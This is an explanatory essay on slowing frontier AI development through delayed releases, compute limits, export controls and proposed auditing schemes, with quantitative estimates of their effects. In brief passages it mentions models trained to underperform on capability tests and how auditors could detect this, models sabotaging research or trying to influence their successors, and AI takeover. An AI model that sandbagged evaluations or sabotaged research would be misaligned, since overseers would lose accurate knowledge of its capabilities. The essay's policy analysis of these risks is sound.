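In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI acknowledged on 18 November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. According to the same statement, each model goes through three stages, with a safety review before it moves to the next. Researchers first train and use it in a sealed environment. Employees then use it for their real work before OpenAI offers it to the public.

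In the second stage, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. It can therefore help write the code for its successor before its own public release. Models also do substantial work in the first stage. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow.

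Some of OpenAI's checks restrict internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it in their work. The company can also stop training if the evidence of safety is too weak. When GPT-6.1 was cancelled, Jain said that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers kept using that model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Such a rule could delay development, unlike a review just before release.

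The lag between internal and public models depends on how long a company holds each model before release. Suppose a company normally releases a model one month after finishing it, and a new rule adds two months. The public then gets each model three months after the company's researchers do. If the company holds every model equally long, the lag stays at three months. But if AI progress is accelerating, as Amodei believes, the difference in capability between internal and public models will keep growing.

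OpenAI's schedule shows how quickly such a difference can build up. It was preparing large training runs for later versions of Astra before it released the first. GPT-6.1 was close to launch only 25 days after GPT-6 Astra came out. If the government had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by two more months, OpenAI might have had a better model in-house before the public had seen either model.

If a company delayed a release, it could also delay its transparency report, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI has become.

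### Effects on revenue, rivals and defenders

A release delay can still slow development indirectly, by reducing the money available for training. A short delay has a small effect. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had brought in half of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share) and customers had bought nothing in their place, 19 days without them would have cost 2.6% of a year's revenue. Investors' expectations may matter more. According to Tech Brew, the government began to intervene while AI companies were competing fiercely for customers and many were preparing to sell shares to the public. If investors came to expect long delays for every model, companies might raise less money for chips. But a delay also frees chips that would have served customers, and a company could use some of them for research.

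Delaying a release also slows rivals that want to distil the model, because they cannot query it until it is released. They have to wait or rely on older models.

The strongest argument for delaying releases is that it gives people time to fix security flaws. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer can lengthen this period by giving defenders access first. OpenAI did this with Astra, giving its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers before a wider programme for defenders. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. If the maintainers fix such flaws before attackers have a model that can find them, the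 delay has prevented some harm.

### Do open-weight models catch up during a delay?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that trying to keep dangerous models from attackers is futile because open-weight models are already good enough for their attacks. He wants governments to spend less effort restricting frontier models and more improving cybersecurity. One of his examples is a hacker of doubtful skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer.

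His other evidence is an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. The evaluators found Kimi competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren's argument is therefore persuasive for routine hacking but weaker for finding unknown flaws, the capability that made Mythos and Astra so worrying. For that capability, a few weeks' delay can still help defenders.

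Uren compared Kimi with models that were already on the market, which measures only the public gap, or how far Kimi lags behind the best closed model that customers can use. The true gap is how far it lags behind the best model that exists, including those inside the companies. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the related worry that every week of delay lets open-weight developers catch up with the American companies.

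Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the best public model and nine months behind the best internal one, and all developers advance at the same speed. If the leading company postpones its releases by two months, open-weight models advance while the public closed model stays where it is, so the public gap shrinks to four months. The internal model also advances by two months, so open-weight models are still nine months behind it. When the company resumes its normal release schedule, the public gap returns to six months.

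Nobody outside the companies can measure the true gap well. Open-weight developers may also have better unreleased models, in which case the true gap could be less than nine months. A delayed release can also change the true gap by affecting revenue and distillation, but these effects work in opposite directions and are probably small over a few weeks. A pause in training affects the gap more directly. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, its rivals could catch up by up to 11 days.

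The public gap matters for sales and misuse because customers and most attackers can use only released models. The true gap matters for accidents during development and for which developer first builds a dangerous capability. A pure release delay leaves *D* at zero in the earlier formula min(*D*, *L*), so it gives safety researchers no extra time before the capability first exists.

The same formula gives the extra time defenders gain from a delayed release if *D* is the length of the delay and *L* is the time from the planned release until an open-weight model matches the one held back. If *L* is six months, a two-month delay gives defenders two extra months, but a twelve-month delay gives them only six.

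## How much a limit on compute slows progress

A limit on research compute directly affects development, so unlike a postponed release, it can cause a real delay *D* at the frontier. Its length depends on how much AI progress comes from compute and how much comes from the people and, now, AI systems doing the research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an explicit method for calculating how much a limit on compute slows progress. The paper is about companies whose spending on chips grows more slowly, but the same arithmetic applies when a government sets the limit.

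### From compute to capability

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

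The model has three steps. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, so doubling either has the same effect.

The second step is to model how efficiency improves. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so efficiency (*A*) improves faster when they have more experimental compute (*E*) and more slowly as the easy ideas run out. Whitfill and colleagues write this as d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where λ is the benefit of extra experimental compute and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* approaches λ/β times that rate within months. For OpenAI, they use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental compute.

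The third step combines the first two. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, which grows at a rate *g*, the time horizon grows at a rate of γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*. Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as research compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

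These numbers are at least consistent with past trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Under the formula, that pace requires research compute to grow 3.8-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so compute varies while efficiency stays fixed. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a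 perfect fit). The larger Llama models had trained on no more text than the small ones, which is an inefficient use of compute. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

This is decent evidence that training compute is linked to capability, although it comes from only two families and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. But the test doesn't cover the second step, compute's effect through experiments, which makes up about half of compute's total effect in the model. Historical data can't isolate this effect either, because compute, staff and spending all grew together.

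The same paper projects that if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening lines suggest, both delays would be longer.

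The dates in this projection are already outdated because progress has sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit has the time horizon doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. It puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours. At that pace, models would be able to do one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) around mid-2027. The figures for long tasks are uncertain, however, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR also has not published time horizons for the newest models.

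### Slower growth and one-off cuts

A government could slow the growth of research compute, or it could cut the amount once and then let growth resume. These two limits produce very different delays.

If a limit halved the growth rate of research compute, compute that quadruples every year would double every year instead. The time horizon would then double every 258 days rather than every 129. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, AI would reach one-month tasks in 32 months instead of 16, and tasks that take a person a year (about 2,000 hours) in 62 months instead of 31. In general, a capability that was *T* months away arrives *T* × (*g*/*g′* − 1) months late, where *g* is the old growth rate and *g′* is the new one. The delay starts small and grows for as long as the limit lasts.

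A one-off cut returns a developer to the amount of compute it had some time ago, after which it advances at its old speed. If the cut divides research compute by *k*, the delay is ln *k*/*g*, where *g* is the continuous annual growth rate of compute. For compute that quadruples every year, *g* is ln 4, or about 1.39, so halving compute delays the developer by ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5 years. The developer stays six months behind where it would have been, and the gap does not grow. Cutting compute to a tenth delays it by about 20 months. The same cut causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, puts compute growth at threefold a year, and at that rate halving compute causes a delay of between seven and eight months.

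Only about half of this delay appears at once. New training runs shrink immediately, but the developer keeps every method it has already discovered. It falls behind on methods gradually, because it can run fewer experiments than it would without the limit.

Both formulas also assume that the limit reduces total research compute, but restricting one model may not do so. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and the computing time its researchers spent on reinforcement learning for those models fell by a further 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) shows that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing time.

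### Is compute the bottleneck?

The proportional rule rests on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable. In an appendix, they let algorithmic research depend on both, with about two-thirds of the weight on labour. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute, and because training still needs compute however good the researchers are. The result would be quite different if labour started to grow very fast.

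A study of past discoveries also suggests that progress doesn't depend on compute alone. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, and estimated the compute used to develop each. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, though testing them could require many chips at once. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that large developers use by the tens of thousands. The result is similar for a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

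Barnett's data support a weaker claim than his conclusion that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. They show which ideas a small laboratory could have found, but not how soon, and a team with eight chips has to test its ideas one after another. They also leave out failed experiments, most of the work of checking that an idea holds up at larger scale, and everything that closed developers discovered but did not publish. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute, so they might also have found some of the half of the ideas counted as out of reach.

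The study also found that the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed very few. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of around 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have been harmless to research in 2020 could therefore slow it considerably by 2028. However, a given capability takes less compute to reach over time, which weakens any fixed limit on training.

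### What happens when AI does the research

Research labour started to grow very fast in 2026 because AI systems began to supply it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

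According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3-fold or 3-fold. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the estimated speed-up is 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers.

For compute limits, the cause of the current speed-up in AI progress matters more than its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in order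 to remove information that could speed up other developers.

The acceleration may have another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. No similar jump is visible for Anthropic until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later, in which case the acceleration reveals little about AI doing research. This explanation fits the public data well, including the smaller speed-up across all developers. METR's reading seems more likely, because METR saw much more than the public data and still attributes most of the present pace to AI, but outsiders cannot check that reading.

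If METR is right, AI must be multiplying research labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Training compute, one source of progress, has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends about equally on experiments and labour. With experimental compute unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses the multiplier is now around ten.

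Researchers disagree about how much extra labour speeds up research. Kwa uses a formula in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour, and 1.8 times the labour makes up for a halving of experimental compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain the company was then observing, which would mean about a fortyfold gain in labour. The post argues that researchers working forty times faster would achieve much more than a doubling. This disagreement is about how tightly compute constrains research, and the tighter the constraint, the more a limit on compute can slow progress.

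Tom Davidson, who has written on compute bottlenecks for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck. He adds that compute could still become one later. Some methods may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips would never discover them.

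OpenAI's data fit this picture of partial replacement. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation, and experiments per researcher had reached a record. But the company's compute had also grown a lot, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how unevenly the agents perform. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. People therefore remain a bottleneck in some parts of the work, and extra compute does not remove it.

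The table applies Whitfill and colleagues' extended formula to these possibilities, assuming research compute would otherwise quadruple each year. The last two rows also assume that AI labour has doubled the overall pace of progress, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic.

| What drives algorithmic research | Delay from halving compute once | Delay from halving compute growth, for a capability otherwise a year away |
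|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 6 months | 12 months |
| Compute and human staff | 5 months | 9–10 months |
| Compute and AI labour, if the limit does not affect AI labour | 2½ months | 3 months |
| Compute and AI labour, if the limit reduces AI labour equally | 4 months | 12 months |

AI systems that do research shorten the delay in two ways. Less of the progress depends on the restricted chips, and a developer that advances twice as fast catches up in half the time. But these systems also run on chips, so a limit that covers their inference takes away some of their labour as well as the experiments, and restores much of the delay. If the limit covered only training runs, the developer could still use more AI agents to develop better methods.

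All four rows assume steady progress, which may be too optimistic. If better AI produces better researchers, and they improve AI quickly enough, progress could keep accelerating with no new chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Forethought identifies two obstacles to it. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at a time, and each new generation of models may take months to train. But Forethought also describes a plausible way around both, because more efficient algorithms make experiments and training runs faster. If progress did accelerate this way, slower growth in compute would delay it very little, and only a deep cut in the existing supply could delay it much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, although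 Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Chip export controls on China

The closest thing to a real test is the US attempt to limit China's computing power. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which the government also blocked in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

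The US government later relaxed some of the rules. It blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 licences case by case. The limits have therefore changed repeatedly, and some lasted only a few months.

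Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that export controls have been highly effective. The company competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so its account calls for some caution, but it cites specific figures. One analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute is a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. They have a reason to stress the shortage because they want to buy more chips, but they also know their own companies' needs.

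Chinese models have still stayed fairly close. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". The ln *k*/*g* formula suggests that a fully effective limit would produce a longer lead. A study cited by Anthropic estimates that, under stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the leading developers' research compute differed by the same factor and quadrupled each year, the Chinese companies would be ln 11/ln 4 = 1.7 years behind, or about 21 months. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks stricter policies could secure.

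Leaks in US export controls account for some of the difference. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. DeepSeek reportedly trained a recent model on chips that it could not legally buy. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

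Chinese developers have also distilled American models, which gives them some of the results of American compute without the chips. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a developer has to make its own discoveries. Compute can therefore be very important even when the lag is short, if followers can copy work done on someone else's chips.

Export controls explain only part of the remaining lag. Anthropic says that Chinese companies lack the revenue and capital to pay for as much compute as their American rivals, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. The controls may also have pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that need less compute, and Chinese chipmakers towards replacing Nvidia, though Anthropic sees little evidence that the chipmakers are catching up. Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have come without the controls, or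 how much further behind it would be if companies had been unable to get around them.

Barnett thinks that China already has enough hardware to keep finding better algorithms, so export controls are unlikely to slow that part of its progress. Anthropic replies that this search itself takes a great deal of compute, so a country with more chips will extend its lead in algorithms too. Barnett also describes a trend towards experiments that need more compute, which strengthens Anthropic's argument each year. But if AI agents can do more of the research, the outcome will also depend on who has the best models and enough chips to run them.

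## Ways to limit or redirect the compute of AI companies

To limit research compute, a government has to know how many chips a company has and how the company uses them. The lightest measures only collect this information. Heavier ones limit training runs, the share of chips a company may spend on research, or the models it may use as researchers. The heaviest would put nearly all AI chips in monitored buildings and restrict research itself.

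| Instrument | What someone has to measure | Who would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large runs and clusters | Training compute, chip speed, network speed | A regulator | Usable now, with self-reported figures |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Identity, owners, chip-hours | The cloud provider | Near-term |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is after sale | The seller and the export-control agency | Software exists, but its use is optional |
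| Caps on training runs | FLOP per run | Auditors, or meters on the chips | Auditors soon, meters in the 2030s |
| Rules on dividing compute | Chip-hours by purpose | Auditors inside the company | Ready for trials |
| Limits on using new models for research | End of training, later uses of the model | Auditors inside the company | Anthropic is trying a short version |
| A ceiling on risk | Probability of a catastrophe | Outside risk assessors | No accepted method |
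| Monitored data centres | Every sizeable group of AI chips | Inspectors, including foreign ones | Needs an international agreement |

### Reports, customer checks and chip locations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report large training runs and owners to report large clusters. A cluster counted as large if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would finish a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

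*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to being ready for use. Ansari concludes that the 2023 order showed that governments can run a reporting system, but not whether the reports would stay accurate once companies had a reason to cheat. Neither the United States nor the EU has built an independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report.

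Cloud providers could supply part of that check today. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and chip activity. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything. Power meters are a cruder tool because they can reveal a large cluster, but a climate simulation can look much like a training run. Ansari found no published error rates.

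Customer checks resemble banks' identity checks. A provider would verify who is renting its chips, who owns the customer and what the chips are for. It could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when they reach some fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A 10²⁶-FLOP run takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips at 40% of their top speed, so a provider might raise an alert at 7 million. A customer who spread the work evenly over eleven providers would stay below that level at each, so the providers would have to share their totals.

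Location tracking checks where chips are after they are sold. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. In late 2025, Nvidia announced software for locating its chips, but installing it is optional. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's second essay backs three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for the most advanced exported chips.

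These three measures would mainly slow developers behind the leaders. Customer checks affect developers who rent chips, and location tracking affects those who smuggle them. A leading American company that buys its chips legally and runs them in its own data centres could comply with all three and advance as fast as before. But any rule that did limit the leaders would need similar records.

### Caps on training runs

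A cap forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a cap to a limit based on tests of dangerous capabilities, because tests can miss unknown dangers and a cap applies before the model exists. They would still use broad capability tests to adjust the cap, lowering it if a new model matched an older one with less compute.

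The same paper proposes building chips that stop when they reach a set allowance. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits on each chip count down the allowance and check for a valid licence before letting it continue. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and the chip's owner could tamper with them.

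No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contain it. If chipmakers started today, enough chips would have meters by mid-2032 at the earliest. Until then, auditors would have to check a company's logs against its chip purchases and electricity use. That should work reasonably well for a few large American companies that cannot easily hide a data centre, but much less well for a foreign government that wants to cheat.

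A cap on single training runs also leaves companies free to search for better methods, which account for about half of progress in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If a cap froze the size of the largest runs but did not limit experiments, progress would continue at roughly half its former pace, or faster if AI agents were already speeding up the search.

### Moving chips from research to customers

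In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed limiting a company's total research compute. It suggests introducing the four parts of its scheme roughly in order from the simplest to the most demanding.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. A company would have to use all its compute for inference for outside customers, so auditors could treat any other large job as a violation. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until auditors can enforce a milder limit. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away, the group might skip the pause.

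The milder rule would divide each company's compute, for example with at least 70% serving outside customers and at least 25% going to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do research.

Auditors with extensive access would check how each company divides its compute. The government would also track the capabilities of internal models, perhaps with the ECI and some private tests, and change the minimums if progress was faster or slower than intended. A company might train its models to underperform on those tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by briefly training the models on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained them to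 underperform.

The one-off formula, ln *k*/*g*, gives a rough delay for this rule, but it requires knowing how much compute goes to research now, which companies do not publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, uses an example company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Going from 64% to 5% divides research compute by about 13. If compute would otherwise quadruple each year, the delay is 22 months. The starting share does not change the result much, since a company that starts at 40% would still be delayed by 18 months.

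Some of the published safety research would also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this research would help as much as another 5% of compute, which reduces the delay from 22 months to 16. If AI researchers have already doubled the pace of progress, as METR estimates for Anthropic, these delays fall to 15 and 11 months. When the rule ends, the company can move its chips back to research at once, so the part of the delay that comes from smaller training runs would soon disappear.

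Larsen and Dean propose a simpler version of the scheme, in which companies would first publish regular accounts of how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify them. The accounts would show how much of the compute used to serve customers also produces training data. Otherwise, a company could relabel some of its research as sales. The government would then cap the share of compute used for capabilities research.

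Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. The one-off formula gives nearly 13 months for a fall from 64% to 15%. The two results are close, though nobody has tested either method on a real cut of this size. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the delay to set up a more durable arrangement.

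The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants governments to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, and at what level. If a company passed that level, incentives would lead it to shift compute and staff towards serving customers, building applications, or making automated research safer. This avoids slowing companies before there is a known danger, but it only works if someone notices in time that a company has passed the level.

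### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The third part of the AI Futures scheme, an alternative to dividing compute, would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, the newest model can complete tasks more than four times as long as those the best model allowed to do research can complete.

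This rule has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest, because models nine months apart then differ most. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. Customers could also use a model for months before the company used it to develop its successor, which reverses the usual order. Any tendency in the model to sabotage research might show up during that time.

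This rule is harder to audit than compute shares because auditors have to judge from a model's activity whether it is helping with AI research. Ideally they would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. The rule also needs a clear date on which training ends, but companies often keep training a model after they start using it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's proposal raised this problem and also worried that several generations of more capable models could accumulate before anyone learns how they behave as researchers.

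Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement is a shorter version of the same idea. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, while a future model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He proposes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days to draw a line between the two, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

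The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect depends heavily on who decides what is significant. A company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none qualifies. Even if every step counted, the difference between models would be modest. On the 129-day trend, the newest model's time horizon would be about 60% longer than that of a model 90 days older, and only 8% longer than that of a model 14 days older.

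In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these waits would delay AI. He assumed that the legal wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain.

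| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, research continues with older AI systems, so these delays are far shorter than Häggström's 360 to 540 days. Lifland thinks the waiting period is promising but wants it longer.

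He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic can lose customers by releasing a model late even if its researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security, which may slow its research more than the late start does.

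### A ceiling on risk

The fourth part of the AI Futures scheme would directly limit the risk of a company's activities causing an irreversible catastrophe. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would each estimate that risk over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal limit, for example 1% a month.

Under a risk ceiling, a company could move faster if it showed it was working safely. It would also have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, or to withdraw a model that was trying to influence its successor, neither of which a fixed division of compute rewards. In August the AI Futures Project considered a well-run risk ceiling the best of its four options, partly because a fixed division gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. It expected extra time to be worth more later, when the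 risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research.

Estimates of this kind are easy to dispute. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use a high one to punish a company it disliked. Both are harder with a compute rule, because every company faces the same percentage and anyone with the records can see who exceeded it.

By the end of November the group was arguing against using a closely related approach, at least for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises rules that require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under strong pressure to approve. Dangerous work would then continue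 with official approval. He adds that blocking deployment does not stop thieves from stealing a company's research methods. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

This criticism also applies to the fifth principle in Amodei's essay, which would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland prefers limits on research compute, which do not require anyone to judge how safe a model is. But he agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases, even though this would cause disputes, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

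### Monitored data centres and limits on research

A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues goes much further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) summarises it as an international agreement to prohibit training above a compute threshold. Countries would move every group of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there too. They would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train one model across many small sites.

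This regime would let companies keep running existing models. It focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, governments would also have to control much smaller groups of chips. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because no country could prove to the others that it had kept no copy.

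This is designed to stop frontier development, but Barnett argues that slowing or steering it would require largely the same equipment and institutions. If so, governments could build the monitoring first and decide later how strict to be. Barnett's argument applies less well to a short slowdown within one country, where auditors could work from company records.

Tracking new advanced chips is fairly practical because a small number of factories make nearly all of them. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones and those in secret military sites. If countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use those chips for anything.

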